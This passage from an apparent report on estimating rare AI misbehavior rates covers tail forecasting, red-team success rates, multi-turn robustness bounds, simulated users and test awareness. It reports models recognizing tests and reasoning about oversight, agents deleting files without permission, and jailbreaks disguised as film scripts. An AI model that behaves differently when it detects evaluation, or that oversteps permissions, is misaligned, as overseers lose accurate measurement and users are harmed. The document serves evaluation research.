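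Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise in the few scores that determine the line. The only property of the model that affects this noise is the scale of its tail. When the top scores are ranked in the usual way, the noise tends to make forecasts too high. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only about a third of their misuse forecasts were too low.

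The other parts depend on the shape of the model's tail. Risk scores may rise faster than a straight line at the rare end, or the deployment may contain rare, dangerous inputs of a kind missing from the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum built the second problem into a test where a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimized attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting a better curve to the same scores would not help.

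### Training a model to be easier to forecast

As a remedy, they propose training the model so that its highest risk scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. Making the model riskier could also reduce this error. In one run without protection against this, the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an individual risk score.

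In the password test, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast went from being off by a factor of more than 50 to being off by a factor of less than 2. Training the model only to reduce its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterward, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, a small agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and some rare layouts contained many traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to improve performance.

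The results on real prompts were weaker. In the first attempts, the trained models stopped giving usable replies, so Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts as evidence. A gentler version changed Qwen3-0.6B very little, which still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

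The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and their risk scores for language models covered only the first token of a reply. A model could lower such a score by delaying the misbehavior until later in the reply. They checked for this in the password test by generating longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained one in none. A more basic limit is that training can't directly bring the scores for a rare kind of input closer to the line unless someone has thought to include that kind of input in the training sets.

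### What long sessions would require

None of these studies forecast failures in long conversations or long agent runs. The grid test came closest, because its score covered an agent's whole sequence of moves, but the task was a small navigation puzzle. The steps below are untested.

The evaluator first needs a severity score for the whole session. A judge's rating from 1 to 10 would produce many ties and have a ceiling, and the step from 7 to 8 need not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. It is better to extend the elicitation probability to sessions. The evaluator stops at a turn, regenerates the next reply many times from the same prefix, and counts the failures. If the failure is a particular command, the evaluator may be able to read its probability directly from the model.

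The score should combine all the turns. In a 200-turn session whose riskiest turn has a 1% chance of failure, the chance that the session fails can range from 1%, if every other turn is safe, to 87%, if all the turns are equally risky. The formula for at least one harmful answer combines the turns into one probability per session, which the evaluator can convert to *ψ*. Sampling 100 replies at each of 200 turns would take 20,000 replies for one session, so the evaluator would probably have to sample only a few turns, favoring those that a judge considers risky.

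An evaluator might try to save money by treating each turn as a separate data point, but the turns of a session are not independent. Once a chatbot has accepted a user's false belief, several risky replies may follow. Statisticians measure this clustering with the extremal index *θ*, a number between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits the definition to Leadbetter. If the scores are stationary, meaning that their statistical behavior doesn't change over time, the highest of *n* dependent scores behaves like the highest of *θn* independent ones:

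P(highest score ≤ *u*) ≈ *F*(*u*)^(*θn*)

Here *u* is a high score, and *F*(*u*) is the share of turns that score at most *u*. In many cases, 1/*θ* is the average number of extreme scores in a cluster, though *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes a counterexample.

Suppose one turn in 10,000 passes the target. If turns were independent, about 2% of 200-turn sessions would contain such a turn. With *θ* = 0.1, the bad turns come in clusters of about ten, and only about 0.2% of sessions contain any. Assuming independence exaggerates the rate per session, just as it exaggerates the largest load in the engineering problem of *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015). It also makes the estimate look too precise. A hundred extreme turns in clusters of ten contain roughly as much information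 as ten independent ones, so the standard error is about three times what the formula gives.

Real sessions may not have a usable extremal index. If the hazard rises with the turn number, the scores are not stationary, and *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes earlier work on the difficulty of defining the index in that case. Memory can also last too long, as when a false belief accepted at turn 20 affects every later reply. *Extremal clustering under moderate long range dependence and moderately heavy tails* (2020) concerns sequences with such long memory, whose clusters of extremes can grow without limit. Using one score per session avoids these problems, because then only the sessions need to be independent.

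The forecast can include session length as a covariate, a variable that the tail's parameters depend on. For instance, the evaluator could let both the share of sessions above the threshold and the scale *σ* change with the number of turns. Suppose 1% of 20-turn sessions pass the threshold, with a scale of 0.5, and 5% of 200-turn sessions pass it, with a scale of 0.6. If the shape is zero for both and the target is 3 units above the threshold, the forecasts are 2.5 failures per 100,000 short sessions and 34 per 100,000 long ones. The evaluator would then weight the forecast for each length by that length's share of real use.

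Fitting such a model takes many long sessions. The longest 1% of the coding sessions Zhu and colleagues collected is about 43 sessions. If 5% of those scored above the threshold, the evaluator would have two scores for estimating the tail. A covariate also can't separate the effect of a long history from differences in users and tasks.

### Failures that begin only after many turns

Suppose an agent occasionally deletes files without permission. Ordinary mistakes cause this in 2.5 of every 100,000 sessions, regardless of session length. In one of every 500 long sessions, the agent also loses track, after turn 100, of an early instruction to ask before deleting anything, and half of those sessions end in a deletion. This adds 100 failures per 100,000 long sessions.

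An evaluator who runs a million 20-turn sessions will estimate the tail very precisely, find that the fitted curve matches the data, and forecast 2.5 failures per 100,000. The true rate for long sessions is 102.5 per 100,000, which is 41 times as high. An agent without the second weakness would produce the same distribution of scores in 20-turn sessions, so no statistical method could distinguish the two agents using those data. Adding length as a covariate would not help, because the risk doesn't change between turn 1 and turn 20.

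The error may go unnoticed for some time after release. If 1% of real sessions run past turn 100, the overall rate is 3.5 per 100,000, not far above the forecast. If people begin to trust the agent with longer tasks and that share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 22.5 per 100,000, nine times the forecast.

This is the same problem as the missing attacks in the password test, except that a larger random sample of short sessions can never include the dangerous kind, so the evaluator has to run sessions past turn 100. About 1,500 of them would give a 95% chance of including at least one in which the agent loses track of the instruction. If the severity score reflects this, that session's score may be far above the line fitted to the short sessions, even if the agent happens not to delete anything.

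## What can adversarially chosen conversations say about frequency?

Testers seldom wait for a rare failure to appear in random sessions. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave and refine whatever works. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts or goals that succeeded. This rate depends on which conversations they chose to try, so it isn't a misbehavior rate.

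### Why weights can't correct a success rate

Weights can correct for oversampling only when the selection probabilities are known. If a red-teamer abandons nine ideas and rewrites the tenth 30 times, nobody can calculate how likely that search was to end in that particular conversation, or how often real users would write it. Kinds of conversation that the testers never considered had no chance of being selected.

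Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in two kinds of session and no others.

| Kind of session | Sessions per 10 million | Failure rate | Failures per 10 million | Red-team tests | Failures in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as a film script | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Long conversation about chronic pain | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The true failure rate is 205 in 10 million sessions, or about 2 per 100,000. The red team tried only film scripts and reports a 50% success rate, about 24,000 times the true failure rate. It also missed the long conversations that cause 98% of the failures. If the developer fixes the film-script problem completely, the red team's success rate will fall to zero, but the failure rate will fall by only 2%. If an update doubles the failures in long conversations, the failure rate will nearly double and the red team's success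 rate will stay at 50%.

Even if we knew that film scripts make up one session in a million, multiplying the red team's failure rate by that share would give 5 failures per 10 million sessions, about a fortieth of the true number. We would get even 5 only by assuming that users' scripts work as well as the red team's, which came from a search for the most effective ones.

The success rate also depends on how many tries the testers allow. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a study that compared two attack methods. One method got a single response to each harmful request, while the other got 392 and submitted the most promising one for judging. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 published requests 50 times without using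 any attack, at a setting that makes its answers more random. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The study that published the requests had asked each one once and reported a compliance rate of 31%, but it used a different judge.

### Predicting real use from past failures

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are closer to real use than most adversarial tests because they are real user prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared them with deployment simulation, which uses the new model to replay a representative sample of recent conversations. They used both methods to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common in each of three releases, which gave 27 predictions per method.

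| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation's advantage came entirely from the larger changes. The Challenging Prompts missed six of these, three of which concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right on nine of the ten remaining large changes, only two more than the Challenging Prompts.

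The size of a failure rate on the Challenging Prompts is a poor guide to the rate in use. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in use | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

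On the prompts, violent content was more than twice as common as sexual content, but in actual use it was an eighth as common. No single conversion factor could fix this, so Williams and colleagues used the three previous models to fit a separate relationship for each category. For GPT-5.4, the converted estimates were less accurate than the simulation's in six of nine categories. The conversion worked fairly well for violence, giving 12.1 per 100,000. For non-violent wrongdoing it gave 0.7, too low by a factor of 16, while the simulation gave 12.0. A test of the overall difference had a *p*-value of 0.047, but the team does not treat the result as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes.

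Without a breakdown by conversation length, the comparison doesn't show whether either method can predict changes in failures that occur mostly after 100 turns.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes similar tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models had handled poorly. It warns that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". On the mental health test, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave unacceptable replies 72.7% of the time, and the October version did so 7.4% of the time. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users received such replies.

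Tests built from an old model's failures can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are independent. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, even though users would see no improvement.

### What adversarial conversations are good for

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, even if random testing found none. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" in this way and can reveal problems nobody had thought to look for. Repeatedly regenerating the failed reply then shows how often the model fails after that conversation history, but not how often users produce such a history.

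Successful attacks also supply transcripts of failures, which the sampling methods need. The evaluator can use them to train a proposal for importance sampling, or to find early warning signs for the progress score that guides splitting. The final estimate can still be unbiased, because it uses new sessions with known weights and does not count the attacks. But a proposal trained only on the film scripts in the medical example might almost never produce a failure in a conversation about chronic pain.

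An attack success rate can be a misbehavior rate if the target distribution is a population of attackers. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines such a population mathematically. It links questions with similar meanings into a network and treats an attack as a random route through it. One kind of simulated attacker tends to move closer to a harmful goal after the model answers and to back away after a refusal. Because the researchers drew attacks at random from a known distribution, they could calculate ordinary confidence intervals for the share that succeeded. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval reached 70%.

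That figure applies only to the simulated attackers. To include attackers in an overall failure rate, the developer would need to know how many there are and how closely they resemble the simulated ones. If 1 in 10,000 real sessions came from such attackers and 40% of those sessions failed, those attackers would add 4 failures per 100,000 sessions.

*BEAVER* (2025) also samples from a chosen distribution, but measures the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a threshold. In its set of adversarial privacy prompts, that share was at least 42% for each of five models, with 95% confidence. The share of replies that fail could be much lower, because a risky prompt may not cause a failure every time. These distributions tend to contain short interactions. For example, the dialogue safety tests in *Lumos* (2025) last three turns.

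### Ranking conversations by effort

Even without knowing how often users will write something, an evaluator might guess that they are more likely to stumble on a simple request than an elaborate one. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, tried to turn this idea into a measure of risk. They define a conversation's complexity as the amount of information needed to specify the user's messages, given what came before. The exact quantity, called Kolmogorov complexity, is impossible to compute in general. They approximated it with the probability that a language model, LLaMA-2, gives to each user message *u*ᵢ after the history *h*ᵢ₋₁:

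complexity ≈ −log₂ P(*u*₁) − log₂ P(*u*₂ given *h*₁) − … − log₂ P(*u*ₙ given *h*ₙ₋₁)

The result is in bits, and each additional bit means the messages are half as probable under LLaMA-2. The lowest complexity among all conversations that produce a given harm indicates how easy that harm is to reach.

Burden and colleagues applied the measure to about 40,000 red-team conversations with four kinds of model. The simplest harmful conversation had a complexity of 43.7 bits for a model without safety training and 73.5 bits for the one with the strongest safeguards. The second figure comes from only 22 harmful conversations. Harmful conversations were generally more complex than harmless ones. Complexity had a correlation of 0.949 with the length of the user's messages, so it added little information beyond length.

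Burden and colleagues then proposed a risk score that weights each conversation's harm by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, as if that were its probability. The 43.7-bit conversation, a four-word request for sexual talk, has a weight of 7 in 100 trillion. If that were its real probability, ChatGPT, which reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day, would get the request about once every 16 years. They acknowledge that real inputs may not follow this rule, but argue that the score still gives an upper limit on risk. However, that limit includes an unknown constant multiplier, which could be enormous.

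The error grows with the length of the conversation because the bits add up. If each of 100 user messages contributes 50 bits, the total is 5,000 bits and the weight is effectively zero. The score therefore gives almost no weight to failures that require a long conversation, even if thousands of people have conversations of that kind every day, each worded differently.

The measure may still help show where a long conversation changed direction. Burden and colleagues applied it to journalist Kevin Roose's 2023 exchange with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Complexity rose sharply when Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", shortly before some of its most disturbing replies. A single conversation can't show whether such jumps usually precede failures.

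### Guarantees for the worst case

A worst-case guarantee would make it unnecessary to know what users write. If a model had at least a 99.999% chance of getting through a session safely whatever the user did, its misbehavior rate could not exceed 1 in 100,000 sessions under any target distribution. But a low misbehavior rate does not imply a worst-case guarantee. The chatbot in the medical example fails in about 2 of every 100,000 sessions, yet an attacker who knows about the film scripts can make it fail half the time.

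Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to provide a guarantee for conversations. They define robustness over *k* turns as the lowest probability, across all permitted attackers, that every turn is safe. Let *g* be the lowest chance of staying safe for one more turn, from any safe point in a conversation and against any permitted message. Then

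robustness over *k* turns ≥ *g*ᵏ

With *g* = 0.95, the guarantee is 60% for 10 turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. A 99% guarantee for 200 turns would require a *g* of about 0.99995, or at most one failure in 20,000 turns under the worst conditions.

To improve on this bound, the paper groups similar conversation histories into clusters and estimates safety separately within and between them. It also introduces persistence, which requires that on each turn, with probability at least *β*, the conversation stays safe and keeps a certain share of its distance from the unsafe region. The paper presents *β*ᵏ as an improvement on *g*ᵏ when *β* is greater than *g*, but its definitions don't allow *β* to be greater than *g*. Staying safe while keeping enough distance can't be more likely than staying safe, and both probabilities must hold for every safe history and every permitted attacker.

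The paper's combined bound has a similar problem. Algebraically, it equals the clusters-only bound multiplied by *β* once for each move between clusters, so it can't be higher than the clusters-only bound. But for LLaMA-2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the clusters-only bound.

The experiments also don't measure the worst case. In the main tests, an attacker can change up to five characters of a reference message, but the researchers estimated safety from about 100 random edits per cluster. Suppose one permitted edit in 10,000 always causes a failure. A sample of 100 edits has a 99% chance of missing it, but the true guarantee is zero because an attacker could choose that edit. Even if random edits were enough, 100 safe results would support only *g* ≥ 0.97 with 95% confidence, which guarantees about 55% safety over 20 turns and 0.25% over 200.

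The reported guarantee for LLaMA-2 falls from 36% over five turns to 2% over 20, the longest conversations tested. Liu, Chong and colleagues also tried conversations that escalate toward a harmful request, and LLaMA-2 stayed safe in 55% of the five-turn conversations and 22% of the 20-turn ones. A model can stay above a supposed minimum against one attack and fall below it against another, so these results don't establish the bounds, though the researchers take them as support. The attacks followed fixed templates rather than adapting to the model's replies, and the longer ones began with harmless filler.

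The researchers acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers only small edits, not changes of meaning. A user who gradually draws a chatbot into a delusion over 100 turns is not making five-character edits to a reference message, so even a correct guarantee of this kind would not limit how often such conversations happen.

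## How do simulated users and artificial test settings bias the estimate?

An evaluator who needs thousands of new 100-turn conversations usually has to simulate the users. The misbehavior rate measured this way applies to real users only if the simulator behaves as they would. Importance weights can't correct for the simulator's mistakes, because the simulator's probabilities cancel out of the weights.

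### How small errors grow over a session

Suppose a chatbot can fail in a certain way only after a user has stayed on a risky subject for 20 turns. At each turn, a real user stays on the subject with probability 0.95 and a simulated user with probability 0.85. The shares that reach the end are

real users: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, simulated users: 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4%

If 1 in 1,000 of the sessions that get this far ends in failure, the true rate is about 36 per 100,000 sessions in which the subject comes up, but the test would give about 4 per 100,000. A simulator can also make the estimate too high. One that stays on the subject with probability 0.99 reaches the end in 82% of sessions, which makes the estimate 2.3 times the true rate.

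A difference of one percentage point in the probability that a session continues past each turn matters in long sessions. If the probability is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the share of sessions that reach the end is 19% too low after 20 turns and 65% too low after 100.

There is a general limit on the error. Let *ε* be the largest difference, after any history, between the probabilities that real users and the simulator give to any set of possible replies. Over *n* turns, the two misbehavior rates per session satisfy

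|*p*(simulated) − *p*(real)| ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ ≤ *nε*

This holds because one can pair real and simulated sessions so that the user's replies match with probability at least 1 − *ε* at each turn, and two sessions whose replies all match have the same outcome. For rare failures, the limit is too loose to help. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 over 100 turns, *ε* must be below 1 in 10 million to guarantee an error smaller than the rate itself, which is a closer match than any study with human participants could confirm.

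### Comparisons with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. They then had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its sessions with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of sessions.

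The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving complete information early and rarely complaining about mistakes. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways.

| Share of user turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Unrealistic messages don't always lead to unrealistic outcomes. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. For GPT-4o the gap was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. So an evaluator can't judge a simulator's estimates by how human its writing looks.

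In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the shop tasks from the same test. When they changed only the simulator, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

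On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of this gap probably comes from the way the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than the simulated runs suggested.

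Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average. The 18 tasks had an average simulated success rate of 50% by design, and the average with American participants was 45.2%, but the gap between simulated and real success rates at a given difficulty level averaged 15 points. A simulator that gives a reasonable overall rate may still give a poor one for a particular group of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with an average gap of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points.

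Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, studied open-ended chats instead of customer service. They had seven simulators attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, then compared the simulated and real conversations on eight features, such as emotion, feedback and length. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a detailed character. The simulators built by prompting general-purpose models also gave much more positive feedback and more details about the lives of the users they were playing.

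GPT-4o-mini's simulated conversations had the same average length as real ones, 7.01 turns, but did not reproduce which subjects had longer conversations. Across the 16 subjects, its average lengths had a correlation of only 0.18 with the real ones. The study provides little evidence about long sessions because the researchers stopped every simulation after turn 10. They also took their WildChat data from the non-toxic subset, which excludes some of the conversations most relevant to misbehavior.

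### A more favorable result

Tests with simulated users match tests with real people more closely when the simulator is given more information about the person it imitates. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on a math problem or a document with one of nine AI assistants. They had GPT-4o play the user and compared ratings of the assistants in simulated and real conversations. For math tutoring, adding a profile of the user's habits raised the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. For document writing, a profile that also covered the user's knowledge and preferences raised it from 0.55 to 0.70. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

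These correlations support using simulators to compare assistants, but they don't show that the simulated failure rates are accurate. A simulator that made every assistant fail ten times too often could still rank them perfectly. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation they wanted to reproduce. Evaluators have no such conversations for users of an unreleased model. The real conversations also averaged only seven or eight turns.

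Some disagreement between simulated and real users is unavoidable, because real users also differ from each other. In 35% of cases where two participants worked on the same math problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. A single typical simulated user would miss this variation, and rare failures may depend on the least typical users.

### From task success to misbehavior

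All four studies measure task success, ratings or conversational style, so any conclusion about misbehavior has to be inferred from them. A simulated user who is patient and explains everything clearly would probably cause fewer of the failures that follow from confusion or anger. But one who praises the chatbot and shares personal details might cause more flattery and emotional dependence than real users do. Tests with the same simulator could therefore underestimate how often one failure happens and overestimate how often another does.

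Simulated users also rate the agent's behavior too favorably. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored the agent's overall quality higher than people did, by 18% of the rating scale. An evaluator who counted only the failures that the simulated user objected to would miss some.

### Simulators that drift during the conversation

Developers train most language models to act as helpful assistants, and a model playing a user may slip back into that role. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for signs of this inside Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They used the average difference in its internal activity between the two to measure how strongly the model was representing the user's role.

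They then had the model write the user's messages in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. The measure fell as the conversations went on, for all four kinds of prompt used to describe the user. In a separate tutoring test, the measure had a correlation of 0.43 with a judge's ratings of how closely the simulated messages resembled real ones. This suggests that the simulator becomes less realistic later in the conversation, when the failures of interest occur. But the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from one small model. The assistant's messages also came from real logs, so the simulator's drift could not affect them.

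A simulator also controls when the user leaves, and therefore how many sessions become long. Jeong and colleagues tested whether models can predict this, using 735 real conversations, each eight turns long. After each turn, a model predicted whether the user would give up at that point. GPT-5.4 identified the correct turn in 3.9% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. A random choice among the eight turns would have been right 12.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 predicted the departure too early in 26% of conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash in 59%. If a simulator can't predict when people leave an eight-turn conversation, we have little reason to trust the number of 200-turn conversations it produces.

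### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Even with a perfect simulated user, a test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work would be overseen.

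| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

In each of the six groups of traditional tests, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in real traffic seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

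A model may not notice that it is being tested, even when the test is detectable. In the mathematics results, the detector recognized nearly all of the transcripts as tests when asked, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test and rarely considered oversight. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 failed to notice, since a model could recognize a test without writing that down.

The study gives only limited evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. A judge model more often concluded that reasoning about being tested had affected GPT-5.2's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. To measure the effect on failures, researchers would have to run the same task with and without the signs of a test and compare the failure rates.

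The size of the bias depends on how many tests the model recognizes and what it does then. If it recognizes a share *d* of test sessions, and fails at rate *a* in those and *u* in the others, the test measures

*m* = *da* + (1 − *d*)*u*

Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and otherwise fails as often as it would in real use. If it recognizes 27% of the tests, the estimate is 27% too low. If it recognizes 99%, the estimate is one hundredth of the true rate. The estimate could also be too high, if a model fails more often in situations it treats as fictional.

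A long simulated conversation gives the model more chances to notice something odd. If each turn had a hypothetical 2% chance of revealing the simulation, the model would recognize 87% of 100-turn conversations as simulated by the end. The traditional tests in the study were coding tasks, exam-style questions and alignment scenarios, so the results don't show how easily a model detects a simulated user in a long chat. Simulated tool responses can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested.

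### How developers use simulated conversations

OpenAI's earlier mental health tests gave the new model a fixed conversation history, so it could not change how the conversation had developed. In its safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI described these conversations as typically very long and close to a worst case, with undesired behavior from past models in the earlier turns.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). An adversarial simulated user responds to the model, so each conversation can take a different course, and a judge checks every model reply instead of only the last. OpenAI still reported using such tests in July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and in an August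 update.

The reported score is the share of the model's replies that comply with policy, not the share of conversations without a failure. If 99% of replies comply and each conversation has 50 replies, the share of conversations with at least one bad reply could range from 1%, if every reply in those conversations is bad, to 50%, if each of them has only one bad reply.

A better score on such a test does not guarantee a lower failure rate in real use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 outperformed its predecessors in all of these simulated mental health tests, but Williams and colleagues found that failures involving emotional reliance were about two and a half times as common in real traffic with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. These results are compatible because the simulated users were adversarial, while the real traffic included every kind of conversation, most of them probably short, and its mix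 may have changed between the two models.

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automates the process for any behavior an evaluator can describe. A language model invents scenarios meant to bring out the behavior, then simulates the user and any tools in conversations with the model under test. A judge scores each transcript. Bloom's main result is an elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behavior. Because the scenarios are meant to produce the behavior, this rate has the same limits as a red team's success rate.

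### Partial remedies and the bias they leave

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not work. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

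Steering the model's internal activity toward the user's role has a similar problem. In the tutoring test, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages and the ordinary simulator in 39.4%. Jeong and colleagues found that strong steering raised the simulator's rate to 57.2%. It also made the simulator worse at imitating particular students, so the simulated population would be less varied than the real one.

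A simulator can instead learn from real users' messages. Liu, Yun and colleagues found that UserLM, a simulator Microsoft researchers trained on WildChat, was generally the closest to real users, although some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. It was less realistic in deciding when to stop. In the customer service study, UserLM and three other specialized simulators resembled people less than the best general-purpose models did, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialized models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. Ordinary logs also provide few training examples of the users who matter most, such as a distressed person writing at turn 150, because most of the logged conversations are short.

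Evaluators can correct some differences by weighting simulated sessions to match real ones on logged features. If 5% of real sessions and 1% of simulated ones exceed 100 turns, each long simulated session gets a weight of 5. But suppose 20% of the long real sessions involve a distressed user, compared with 2% of the long simulated ones, and only those sessions can fail. Even if the simulator imitates distressed users perfectly, the weighted estimate for long sessions is a tenth of the true rate. Matching on distress as well would fix this example, but not differences that aren't logged. Matching session lengths to an old model's logs can also bias the estimate if people would talk to the new model for longer.

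Starting from real prefixes gives the simulator's errors fewer turns to accumulate. In the first example, suppose the evaluator starts from logged conversations that have already covered 15 of the 20 risky turns. Real users would complete the other five turns 77% of the time and simulated users 44% of the time, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1.7 instead of 9. However, the earlier replies would come from an older model, and the sudden change in the user's style might reveal the test. None of the studies above measured how combining real prefixes with simulated users affects misbehavior rates in long sessions.

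An evaluator can run the test with several simulators and report the range. A wide range shows that the result depends on the choice of simulator, as Seshadri and colleagues found, but a narrow range may only mean that the simulators share a bias. Most of the general-purpose simulators in the customer service study made the agent look too successful, so averaging their results would probably not have removed the error. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of the tasks. This can reveal errors in the estimated rates of common outcomes, but a few hundred human conversations would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

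## How can an estimate be checked when the failure is almost never seen?

Confirming an estimate by counting failures would require running the millions of sessions that importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation are meant to avoid. Evaluators can instead test the method on easier problems, or look for signs that its estimate depends on something it shouldn't.

### Repeated runs

Repeating the whole procedure with new random choices shows how much chance affects the estimate, but a method can give the same wrong estimate every time.

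Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS, their splitting method for single tokens, five times on each of 264 rare tokens. The runs typically differed by 26% or less. The average error varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000). Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variation in error.

Changing the assumed distribution of internal activity revealed more than changing the random seed. On 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, GA-AMLS with its standard distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for about 8% of the tokens. With a normal distribution, which makes extreme values rarer, its estimates were that low for 92%.

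Repeating the estimate also often fails to reveal a lopsided proposal in importance sampling. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes files and leaks passwords, 99% of tests missed the leaks and gave an estimate five times too low, so ten repetitions would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

### Events whose rate is known

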